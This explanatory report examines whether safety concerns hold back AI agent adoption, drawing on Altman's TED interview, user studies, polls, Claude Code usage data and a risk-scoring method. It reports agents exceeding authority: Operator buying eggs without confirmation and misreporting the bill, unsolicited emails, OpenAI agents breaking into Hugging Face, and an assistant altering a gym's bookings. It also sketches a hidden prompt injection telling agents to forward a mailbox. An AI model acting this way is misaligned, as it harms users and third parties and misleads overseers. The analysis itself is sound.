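# Safety barriers to the adoption of AI agents, and how developers can reduce the early risks

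## What AI agents do, and why their safety is said to decide whether people use them

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools to complete a task. A language model by itself only produces text. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, that text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. In an agent, a second program also reads the text and runs parts of it as commands. A tool is anything the agent can operate in this way, such as a browser, a mailbox, a command line or a payment service. Some tools only gather information, while others have what Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, call side effects, such as a bank transfer.

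*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) defines an agent broadly, as any software that accesses a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. Both a script of a few dozen lines and a commercial coding assistant can meet this definition. Many products are both chatbots and agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in OpenAI's own records that in one week of June 2026 about a fifth of exchanges in ChatGPT used an external tool, compared with three fifths in Codex, the company's agent for programming and other computer work.

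### A restaurant booking, step by step

Suppose a user connects a mailbox and a payment card to an agent, then asks it to book a table for two on Friday at seven and email the details to a friend. Each connection gives the agent a permission, which is a technical right to read, change or send something.

The agent then works in a loop. The control program around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with one action, such as opening the restaurant's booking page. The harness carries out that action, adds the result (the text of the page) to the record, and sends the model the longer record. The cycle repeats until the model replies that the task is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the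 outcome.

An agent chooses each step using the result of the last, so it can cope with things its user did not foresee. OpenAI showed this in early 2025 when it launched Operator, an agent that used a web browser with a keyboard and mouse as a person would. In the demonstration, a restaurant had no table at seven, only at 6:15 or 7:45. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in a newsletter about the launch that Operator would ask the user what to do in such a case, and would ask again before completing the booking. That second question is an approval prompt, a request that the user allow a particular action before the agent takes it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, users took over the browser to type in card details, and the company trained Operator to decline banking transactions.

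If a chatbot gets the restaurant's opening hours wrong, it has only produced a false sentence, which the user may notice before acting on it. An agent working from the same wrong hours books the wrong evening, pays the deposit and emails the friend without anyone checking first. The user can probably cancel the booking, and may or may not get the deposit back. The email is an irreversible action, meaning that nobody can fully undo its effects. The wrong date also stays in the agent's record, where every later step can use it.

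The NZ Herald reported a small example from February 2025, in which OpenAI's Operator was looking for cheap eggs for a journalist and bought some without asking. OpenAI said Operator was supposed to require confirmation before any purchase. The tip, delivery and other charges alone came to $18.24, and Operator then misreported the final bill as $19.68. A chatbot could have recommended the same overpriced eggs without costing anyone money.

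OpenAI measured Operator's error rate before launch. According to Mowshowitz's account of the figures, Operator made errors on 13% of standard tasks when it didn't ask users to confirm its actions, and on 5% of tasks the error was serious, such as emailing the wrong person. Confirmations cut those rates by 90%, which would leave a serious error in roughly one task in 200. These figures are for a model from early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The trade-off still applies, because confirmations that prevent mistakes also use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

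OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, the safety document for the launch, also warned of prompt injection, which is text placed in content an agent reads so that the agent will follow someone other than its user. The restaurant's page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, with instructions for any visiting agent to forward the contents of the mailbox. Even without an attacker, an agent may take an out-of-scope action, which is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it helps the task. Tiffany and colleagues mention a browsing agent that met a "not found" message during a search, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

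Permissions alone do not determine which actions are in scope. In an example from the same paper, sending money is right when the user has asked the agent to refund whoever paid them last week but theft when the user has asked for a summary of the inbox, even though the agent has the same permission in both cases.

### Altman's argument at TED

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a claim about the market based on these worries in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, on 11 April 2025. The Singju Post published the transcript. Anderson had tried Operator for the same task, booking a restaurant, and was impressed until it reached the credit card step. "I declined in this case to go forward," he told Altman, and called the technology an incredible superpower that was also a little scary.

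Altman first answered that anyone can say no and read the card number to the restaurant over the phone. He then argued that the stakes are much higher than before when an AI system with access to someone's computer and accounts makes a mistake. People will not use an agent, he said, unless they trust it not to empty their bank account or delete their data. He concluded that safety and capability are becoming a single dimension, and that "a good product is a safe product". On this view, OpenAI's progress depends on its ability to make agents people can trust.

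This argument holds only if users perceive the risk, act on it by withholding their card details or access to their mailbox, and developers gain something by reducing it. Each of these premises could be false even if the others are true. Altman gave no figures for any of them on stage, and the idea that customers already reward safety is convenient for the head of a company that sells agents.

*US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that half of US adults in a survey by the fraud-prevention firm SEON were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, even for a purchase they had asked for. But an emptied bank account is easier to picture than an invisible instruction on a booking page. Users can therefore fear the wrong risks, and a developer who follows their fears will then fix the wrong problems.

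The premise about reward is even shakier. It requires that customers can tell a safer agent from a riskier one before anything bad happens, and that the person who chooses the agent is also the one it might hurt. Anderson raised the second problem with Altman, saying that he could decline to use an agent but someone else might still send one out onto the internet. A site owner who gets unsolicited email from a stranger's agent is not the developer's customer. Altman agreed that agents would be clicking around the internet even if some people were uncomfortable with it, and called this the "most interesting and consequential safety challenge" so far. When Anderson pressed for red lines, Altman pointed to OpenAI's preparedness framework, the company's internal rules for measuring and reducing severe dangers before a release. That is a sensible answer, but it doesn't rely on customers rejecting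 unsafe agents. Safety and quality therefore seem to converge for harms that fall on the user and that the user can trace back to the agent, but much less so for other harms.

Altman also compared agents to early online shopping. He once refused to enter his card number on the internet because his parents had convinced him someone would read it, so he filled out the form and then phoned in the number. People became comfortable after anti-fraud systems arrived, and Altman expected the same to happen slowly with agents. The comparison partly holds, because most shoppers never learned how encryption works and came to rely on companies that took on the job of catching fraud and, in many cases, its cost. But agents can cause a different kind of loss. A bank can return money lost to a stolen card number, but no anti-fraud system can undo the disclosure if an agent with access to a mailbox sends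 a private letter to the wrong person.

### Learning from release while the stakes are low

Earlier in the interview, Altman pointed to OpenAI's safety record, and Anderson objected that a track record is beside the point for a technology whose power keeps growing. Altman replied that developers learn to build safe systems by releasing them before they are perfect and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Agents seem to be the product this argument fits least, because Altman himself said that they make mistakes more serious.

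The best reply to Altman is that the stakes depend on an agent's permissions as well as its model. An agent that can only reserve tables without a deposit may embarrass its user, but the same agent could ruin them financially if it had their bank login. A developer can therefore keep the early stakes low by limiting an agent's permissions at first. This is the idea behind staged release, in which an agent gets more users or more permissions only after it has met set conditions.

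That reply depends on the limits holding, which they did not always do in 2026. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a test. Customers' reluctance to hand over a card would not have prevented this. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that he would not read too much into one incident, but that he now expected OpenAI to be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". (Alignment means getting a model's behaviour to match what people intend.) In the TED version, customers' distrust held agents back. By September, the developer also had to wait for its own controls to catch up with the models before a release could go ahead.

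### Too little trust and too much

Altman's own behavior is a counterexample to the premise that people act on their fears. In January 2026 he told a group of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but dropped the resolution after two hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule* quotes his reason: "the agent seems to really do reasonable things." He assumed other users were doing the same. He worried that because agents are so convenient and fail so rarely, people will hand over control and hope for the best, although the rare failures may be catastrophic. He also worried that society could "sleepwalk" into trusting complex models before anyone has built the security they need.

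This could happen even to a careful person. If an agent did serious damage once in every thousand tasks (an illustrative figure), someone who had given it a hundred tasks would have about a 90% chance of having seen nothing go wrong (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). Their experience would suggest that the agent was safe, yet a million such users would together have suffered around 100,000 serious failures. Only someone who can see many users' results, usually the developer, can know this. Personal experience reveals common failures more reliably than rare ones, and Altman was worried about the rare ones.

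The following month, other people talked Altman out of it. He told the Cisco AI Summit that he was keeping "two laptops" for the time being, according to Sozai's transcript, *Frontier Models & AI*. The second laptop is presumably a homemade sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, accounts and networks an agent can reach. Altman added that he did not think anyone had a great answer yet for balancing security against usefulness. He also warned at the summit that companies that cannot quickly take on what he called AI co-workers would be at a huge disadvantage. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible* attributed slow adoption largely to unresolved questions of governance, security and data access.

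Researchers who study how people work with machines named both failings long before language models existed. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) recounts, misuse means relying on automation too much, and disuse means neglecting it, often because of false alarms. For agents, under-use means withholding a task that the agent would have done well enough, given how serious a mistake would be. Over-trust means granting permissions that the agent's reliability does not justify. The remedy in this literature is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what a system can and cannot do. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) takes this idea from a model by Lee and See.

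People can trust agents too little and too much at the same time. The same person might refuse an agent a card with a low limit and then connect a mailbox that can reset the password to every account they own. This complicates the TED argument a good deal, because a developer can't treat rising use as a sign that its safety work is succeeding when it may mean only that people have stopped checking. A reassuring screen that doesn't reduce the risk will persuade hesitant people to use the agent and expose them to harm. An agent may also become much safer while cautious users, who can't see the improvement, keep doing the job by hand.

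### Where agents stand in late 2026

Agents are now common in software work but much less common elsewhere. In OpenAI's June 2026 data, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, against 17.3% of users with company accounts, and the most common tasks in both groups were related to software. The gap between software and other work may have causes other than fear. The researchers note that the results of programming are comparatively easy to verify. Programmers also usually keep earlier versions of their files, so a bad change is easier to reverse than a bad email. The researchers also think adoption depends on whether an organisation has the right files, skills and review processes.

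Agents for everyday tasks have only just reached a mass public. On 17 November 2026 Google announced a free Task mode for its Gemini assistant, which Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) describes as rolling out to hundreds of millions of people in six countries. In Google's example, Gemini phoned two car dealerships at once, waited on hold, booked a service and added it to the calendar. It can also use the user's emails, passwords and payment cards, and buy things within a spending cap the user sets. It is too early to tell how many of those people will do what Anderson declined to do.

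## What individuals and companies hold back from AI agents

At TED, Altman argued that people will not use an agent unless they trust it with their money and data. The best test would be a trial that gives two similar groups the same agent, adds effective extra protections for one group, and measures how much work each group delegates. If safety is the barrier, the protected group should delegate more. Researchers have mostly relied on less direct evidence, observing small groups as they try an agent, analyzing existing users' records, and polling people who have never used one. Usage records leave out anyone who was too worried to sign up, and poll respondents face no consequences if they are wrong about what they would do. People who say they don't trust an agent may also mean either that it might do damage or only that it might do the job badly.

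### Twenty students and an email to a professor

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, came closest to putting people in the position of a real user. At Virginia Tech they sat 20 students down with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can run commands, browse the web, edit files and send messages. All 20 were computer science undergraduates who had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student used the agent for five tasks, always in the same order, and then rated it on scales from 1 to 5. The average ratings that matter most here were:

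| Task | How well the agent did | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder of documents | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit and whether anything was missing | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

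Students wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with three of the other four tasks, the exception being the schedule. This was because OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to anyone. All 20 students complained about this in their written comments, and 18 said they had wanted a preview.

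Many of them had little objection to the email itself. One student thought it risky to let the agent send without a check, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided." Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning dissatisfaction that an agent acted without authority, even when the result was good. They saw a milder case in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" the file.

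The task, however, was to write *and send* an email. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it, but still thought that something should have stopped the agent until a person had read the text. In the plain sense of the word, that student had authorised the email, but had not given up the chance to check the wording first. A developer therefore can't work out what a user has authorised from the instruction alone, at least when the instruction covers a text that has not been written yet.

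The students also rated the email lowest for quality, so some of their lack of trust may be disappointment with its quality. That explains less well why they wanted to be asked first, because they rated the schedule second lowest and hardly anyone minded that the agent had gone ahead with it.

Pochampally and colleagues attribute the reaction to irreversibility combined with visibility to other people, rather than to high stakes. Their evidence is that the submission check had the highest stakes of the five tasks but caused no such alarm. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because OpenClaw only told the students which file to submit and left the submitting to them, so the students were comparing an action with advice. The researchers had also classed both tasks as irreversible, so irreversibility alone can't explain the difference. They acknowledge that they can't separate it from visibility.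 Doing so would require tasks with only one of these features, such as deleting the only copy of a private file or posting a public comment that the user could take down.

There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The sample was small and came from one department of one university. The documents were synthetic, and the email went to a test account. Participants all did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw OpenClaw act on the outside world. After each task, the researchers asked for its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints even from people with only slight concerns. They also used a version of OpenClaw that never showed users a message before sending it, so they measured reactions to one design, not to agents in general.

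Pochampally and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger, because real emails matter more than test ones and most people are less comfortable with technology than these computer science students. The first reason is persuasive, but the second is less so, since the students also know better than most people what a program with command-line access can do.

After the session, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but none refused to use it at all. Nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday ones. They agreed strongly (4.45 out of 5) that they would use it in future with the right safeguards. The students stated these intentions at the end of a paid session, but their answers suggest that they were unwilling to delegate a particular kind of action, rather than unwilling to use the product.

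### Why privacy concern seemed not to matter

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks but did not use an actual agent. Between April and July 2026, the researchers surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from none (0) to all (4). Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) scored highest, and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51). Respondents would hand over the entire task in 15% of the judgments and none of it in 16%.

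Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each of a person's other answers was associated with willingness to delegate when the rest stayed the same. One extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 of a point more desired automation. For privacy concern, the figure was 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.036 to 0.043). The interval is narrow, so any independent effect of privacy concern in this model must be tiny compared with that of trust, rather than one the study had too few people to detect.

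Privacy may still affect what people hand over, because the calculation compares only people who trust the agent equally and are judging the same area of life. If a man worries about where his bank statements will end up, trusts the agent less as a result, and so keeps his finances to himself, the calculation attributes his refusal entirely to trust. It also leaves out differences between areas of life, and privacy concern was highest in mental health and personal finance.

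The choice of participants also affects the results. Over half of them used language models at least daily, and 62% had a positive attitude to AI. Anyone who avoids AI altogether for privacy reasons could not take part. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, suggests that there are many such people. It found that 51% did not use chatbots, and 54% of these non-users gave concern about their personal information as a major reason. Pew did not ask about agents, but someone who won't type personal details into a chatbot is unlikely to give an agent full access to their mailbox.

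The result for trust is also less informative than it seems. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people trusted an agent to complete the task, so a high score may simply mean that the person thinks the agent is competent. People who want to be rid of a chore may also talk themselves into trusting an agent to do it, in which case the wish for automation causes the trust. People who had already used AI for the same task tended to want more automation, as did those who expected to save money. Respondents who feared that life would become less fulfilling if AI did the task wanted less automation, and no safety measure would change their minds.

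Altman's argument also depends on customers rewarding safety, and the survey offers some support for this. The odds that a person would pay anything for a monthly service were about 50% higher with each extra point of trust, but trust had no significant link to how much they would pay. The median was $5 a month, and about 30% of the answers were zero.

Communication was the area where respondents most often wanted AI to do everything (25.3% of judgments), whereas the students in the Virginia Tech study overwhelmingly wanted a check before an email went out. The tasks differed, but a short written scenario also doesn't let people experience a message going out under their name. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who would accept some automation to describe how the AI should do the task, and people explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override in only 8.8% of the usable answers.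 One of the few who did wanted an agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". People may not think to ask for a confirmation step until an agent has acted without one.

### What users of coding agents do

Programmers have used agents on their own files for long enough to show that their caution eases with experience. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how often users turned these requests off entirely. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%.

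Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. Those with around ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), and more experienced users stopped it in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every step in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs redirecting.

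That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. The data on people who reach 750 sessions exclude anyone who quit in the first week because the agent frightened them. Interruptions are also poor evidence that users are watching for danger. In Anthropic's breakdown, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Fear of harm was not among the five most common reasons.

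Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, so many of the beginners who left the requests on may never have opened the settings. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise in automatic approval is just people configuring the product to their taste. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from 14 August an automated check replaced the user's approval by default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Records from after that date will be a weaker measure of how much users trust the agent, because someone who never changes the settings will now look trusting instead of cautious.

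The figures Anthropic released with that change suggest that approval had already become a formality for many people. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval. They still cared what the agent did, and seem to have focused on the decisions that were worth reviewing.

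The gap that OpenAI found between software and other work also appears in Anthropic's data. In another analysis, of sessions from about 235,000 people up to April 2026, Anthropic found that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. In the February study, Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Almost half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

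It is easy to read too much into the last figure, because an agent may open dozens of files before it sends one message, and a count of actions makes that message look rare. If a typical task took 50 actions (an illustrative number), 0.8% would mean two irreversible actions in every five tasks. The count also doesn't show whether companies were deliberately withholding such actions or just had little need for them.

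The students' answers and the programmers' conduct don't necessarily conflict. The two groups were doing different things, and a bad change to code is easier to undo than a bad email. The students wanted to approve *important* actions, and someone who wants that might still switch off a hundred requests about trivial ones. The usage records don't show whether the experienced programmers had learned that the agent could be trusted with more freedom or had only grown used to nothing going wrong, as Altman feared he had.

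### Why the polls disagree

Almost nobody outside software has used agents enough to leave a record of what they hold back, so the evidence comes from polls. In a survey of 322 US consumers in January 2026, the business research company Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% would let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap things like household supplies. Taken at face value, that result conflicts with a survey of 2,000 US consumers a few months later, in which the marketing agency Croud (2026) reported that 69% were open to AI buying on their behalf without explicit approval.

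Most of the gap comes from how Croud added up the answers. The 69% are people who said yes for *at least one* of the ten types of purchase Croud lists, which range from groceries to new insurance. No more than 27% agreed in any single category. Someone who would let an agent renew a magazine subscription and nothing else counts towards the 69%, and such a total can rise as a pollster lists more categories.

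For household goods alone, 26% of respondents in Croud's survey would let an AI agent buy without their approval, while 11% in Gartner's would let AI make the purchase decision. Chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap, since even a sample of 322 would have a margin of error of only three or four points around 11% if it were random. The wording probably explains a good part of it. Gartner's question suggests that the AI picks the product, whereas Croud's respondents could easily have pictured the agent reordering their usual washing powder. Gartner found much more enthusiasm for help with choosing, with 31% happy for AI to narrow down the options for household supplies.

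Other polls fall in between, again with different questions. Crowdfund Insider's *Digital Commerce Report* (2026) covers a survey by the payments company Adyen in which 51% were willing to let AI handle the entire process, including the final purchase, "once their preferences are set". Respondents were therefore considering a case in which the hard part, setting those preferences, had already gone well. Russell's *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption* reports a survey by the marketing company Quad in which 39% trusted agents to make everyday purchases.

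Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) has the best sample. The research organisation NORC interviewed 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025, drawn from a panel it recruits by selecting households at random. The pollsters described five tasks an agent might do "without needing your approval each time", and between 56% and 74% of respondents were at least somewhat uncomfortable with each. Applying for a loan or credit card was the least popular, and 64% were uncomfortable with an agent buying routine products when they ran low.

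| Poll | Who paid for it | What respondents accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Business research company | AI making purchase decisions, in the most favourable category | 11% |
| Croud | Marketing agency | AI buying household essentials without approval | 26% |
| Consumer Reports | Consumer organisation | An agent moving money between their accounts to avoid fees | 32% |
| Russell | Marketing company (Quad) | Agents making everyday purchases | 39% |
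| Crowdfund Insider | Payments company (Adyen) | AI handling the whole purchase once preferences are set | 51% |
| Croud | Marketing agency | AI buying without approval in at least one category | 69% |

The highest figures come from companies that stand to gain if retailers prepare for AI shoppers. Croud, for example, sells a tool that tracks how AI systems describe a brand. ConsumerAffairs cautioned readers about the sponsor and noted that Croud's press release gave neither detailed field dates nor a margin of error. Croud's sample was representative only in age and gender, so it may differ from the public in income, education or enthusiasm for technology. A commercial interest can also favor low figures, as it might for SEON, which gains if people worry about fraud. Sponsors can produce this spread without cheating, simply by choosing the question and the headline.

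Nearly all of these answers are guesses about something the respondents have not used. Only 1% of the Consumer Reports sample said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of those people were actually describing older services, such as overdraft protection.

Croud's full results include one useful comparison that is missing from the headline. The agency asked about each category twice, once for an agent that buys without approval and once for "instant checkout", where AI completes the purchase after the shopper approves it. Acceptance was higher with approval in every category, rising from 22% to 41% for groceries and from 24% to 31% for insurance renewals. People may see other differences between the two services, but this is about as close as the polls come to testing the safeguard alone. It suggests that loss of control puts off between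 7% and 19% of consumers, depending on the purchase. Around 60% or more did not want AI to do the buying even if they had the final say.

Consumer Reports had broadly similar findings when it asked people what would make them more comfortable with an agent making financial decisions. In response, 47% chose being able to reach a human who could override or stop it, 45% chose approving each action in advance, and 43% chose being able to undo any action easily. About as many wanted a promise of reimbursement. Better safeguards could win over many people, if they mean what they say, but a quarter said that nothing would make them comfortable.

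### Companies and changes that nobody reviews

Companies face a problem similar to the students' when an agent changes software that customers are already using, which engineers call a change to production. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported a sharp turn towards caution in surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked whether companies would let such changes go live without human review if they passed automated tests. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said theirs already did so for certain changes or was building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

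The two samples are only loosely comparable. VentureBeat surveyed different people each time, all of them readers and panel members who had chosen to take part. Of the 140 respondents in August, 16% had no autonomous agents, so the 56% is based on about 118 people. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The August group also contained more people with the final say over AI purchases (53%, against 44% in July). Plumb found that this did not explain the fall, because the figure dropped from 88% to 61% among those decision-makers alone. That check doesn't account for other possible differences between the samples, such as the respondents' industries or the size of their companies.

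The June survey gives another reason for doubt. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 157 enterprises already allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that figure has the same basis as the later ones, the share went from roughly 67% in June to 75% in July and 56% in August, which makes July look unusually high. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* also reports that the share of companies fully trusting automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, although the tests were letting just as many failures through. Companies are unlikely to have changed their minds so much in four weeks. More likely, different people answered. Companies may well have become more cautious in August, but the 19-point drop probably overstates the change, and Plumb says that the data do not establish a cause.

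The companies had grounds for caution. Among August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers. Yet such failures do not seem to make companies hold back. According to the headline on VentureBeat's July findings, companies that had been let down by a bad test were the most likely to take humans out of the process. This is probably because companies that use agents heavily have both more failures and more to gain from speed. A company's willingness to go without review is therefore a poor measure of how safe its agents are.

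### Rival explanations for slow adoption

Interviews with practitioners suggest that companies face other obstacles to using agents even after they overcome a fear of harm, so that fear may not be the main barrier. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about agents in software development. Seven of the companies regularly used AI only as an assistant for tasks such as writing and explaining code. Four had given agents limited tasks of their own, such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the 12 had built more ambitious systems as experiments but had not put them into regular use.

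The practitioners described four obstacles. The agents lacked access to some of the relevant information, which was scattered across departments. They did poorly with in-house programming languages and conventions that hardly appear in the models' training data. Their output varied from one run to the next, so nobody could guarantee how they would behave. Confidentiality rules also limited what the companies could send to an outside provider. Human reviewers caught the resulting errors but could not keep up as the agents produced more. Two practitioners said that on complex or niche work, writing the code themselves was quicker than checking the agent's code line by line.

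In practice, safety and reliability problems overlap. Some companies protected confidential data by running smaller models on their own machines, but these models were less capable than the large ones in the cloud. A manager there might complain that the agent is not good enough, when the reason is that the company would not let a better one see its data. A practitioner in a safety-regulated field wanted reliability for the sake of safety, explaining that before using a tool "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses" in it. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through professional networks that favoured companies already interested in AI, so it is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common they are.

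Consumers complain about reliability too. In a separate Gartner survey of 846 people in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information had wasted their time. These complaints were mostly about advice, but a shopper who has to check every recommendation has little reason to let the same system pay, even if the payment is secure.

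In April 2025 the consulting firm PwC surveyed 308 US executives, who ranked cybersecurity and cost as their top challenges with AI agents (34% each). PwC called these "mostly safe excuses" and said that agents can be made secure. It argued that the real difficulties were those at the bottom of the list: connecting agents across systems (19%), keeping organisational change in step with AI (17%) and getting employees to use agents (14%). PwC offered no evidence that agents can be made secure, and it sells a system for connecting agents across a business, one of the difficulties it called real. Some of its own results also count against its view. Executives were far more willing to trust agents with data analysis (38%) than with financial transactions (20%), which is easier to explain if they are worried about consequences than if security is an excuse.

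Among the 18% of PwC's respondents whose companies used no agents at all, the top reason was the lack of a clear use or business value. Pew's non-users of chatbots answered similarly, with 60% naming lack of interest as a major reason, more than named privacy or accuracy. These people would have to want an agent before its risks could put them off. For companies that are already at least piloting agents, a newer Deloitte survey supports the organisational explanation. Deloitte surveyed 501 US managers and executives at such companies between April and June 2026, and half said their organisations were not making the investments needed to prepare the workforce.

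The evidence suggests that the main barriers differ by stage of adoption. Lack of interest, cost and poor integration best explain why people and companies never start using agents. Safety concerns do more to explain where users stop, which tends to be just short of letting an agent send email, pay for things or make unreviewed changes to live software. Developers who make an agent safer should therefore expect existing users to grant it more permissions before many new users arrive.

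Wharton (2026), the business school at the University of Pennsylvania, argues instead in its guide to agent adoption that agents work and that "the main barriers to adoption are now psychological": doubt about an agent's competence, reluctance to trust it with sensitive information, and unwillingness to give up control. Concerns about control, such as being unable to audit what the agent did, made up 26% of the weight in the decision to adopt AI. Such doubts can still be justified, as with the students who wanted to see an email before it went out and had noticed a real defect in the product.

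The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Some of the advice in Wharton's guide would reduce the risk itself, such as showing users where they can pause, stop or reverse an agent. Other parts would reduce only users' hesitation, without making the agent less likely to make mistakes such as sending the wrong email. Wharton suggests drawing attention to full inboxes and approaching deadlines to encourage use, and says creating a sense of ownership, for example by naming the agent, can raise adoption by up to 20%.

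## Deciding which risks to reduce first

An agent with a mailbox, a browser and a payment card can go wrong in hundreds of ways, so a developer who wants to reduce the risk itself, and not only users' hesitation, has to choose where to begin. Users' fears are an unreliable guide. It is better to list everything the agent could do, estimate the harm from each action, and start with the fix that would remove the most harm for its cost.

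### Scoring each action

The list should come from the agent's permissions, not from the tasks its developer has in mind. A restaurant-booking agent with full access to a mailbox can also delete old messages, forward them to strangers and create filters that hide new ones. For each such action, the developer estimates:

- how likely the agent is to do it wrongly in any one task
- how large the loss would be if nobody put it right
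- whether someone could reverse it, and what that would cost
- how much of the harm would fall on people other than the user
- how likely someone is to notice while there is still time to reverse it

The first three are close to official advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organisations to classify an agent's actions "by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with cyber security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand.

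Developers need to score an agent's effects on other people separately, because the user's gain can hide them. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. A developer who counted only the user's losses would record this as a success, even though the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

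How quickly someone must notice an agent's out-of-scope action depends on what the agent did. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, about 32% said they could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual work (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). A few hours is fast enough if the agent has deleted files that stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, but far too slow if it has emailed a customer list to a stranger.

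### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented.

| What goes wrong | Chance per task | Average loss when it happens | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the wrong evening | 2% | $20 | $0.40 |
| It wipes the mailbox, and there is no backup | 0.01% | $5,000 | $0.50 |
| It wipes the mailbox, and a backup always restores it | 0.01% | $50 | $0.005 |
| It wipes the mailbox, and the user notices before the backup expires nine times in ten | 0.01% | $545 | $0.055 |
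| It sends the user's savings to the wrong account | 0.0001% | $200,000 | $0.20 |

The last column shows the average loss, which is the chance of each mistake multiplied by the loss it causes. The agent books the wrong evening 200 times as often as it wipes the mailbox, but a wiped mailbox costs 250 times as much, so the average losses are nearly equal. If the mailbox has a backup that costs $50 to restore, the average loss from wiping it falls from 50 cents to half a cent, even though the agent wipes it just as often.

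The backup helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If *p* is the chance of the mistake and *d* the chance of noticing it in time, the average cost per task is *p* × [*d* × cost of reversal + (1 − *d*) × full loss]. If *d* is 90%, a wipe costs an average of 0.9 × $50 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $545, about eleven times the $50 it would cost if someone always noticed in time.

The developer can compare possible fixes in the same way. A reliable backup saves about 49.5 cents per task, and halving wrong bookings saves 20 cents. If the backup costs a cent per task and halving wrong bookings would take months of work, the backup should come first. With other costs, the order could be reversed.

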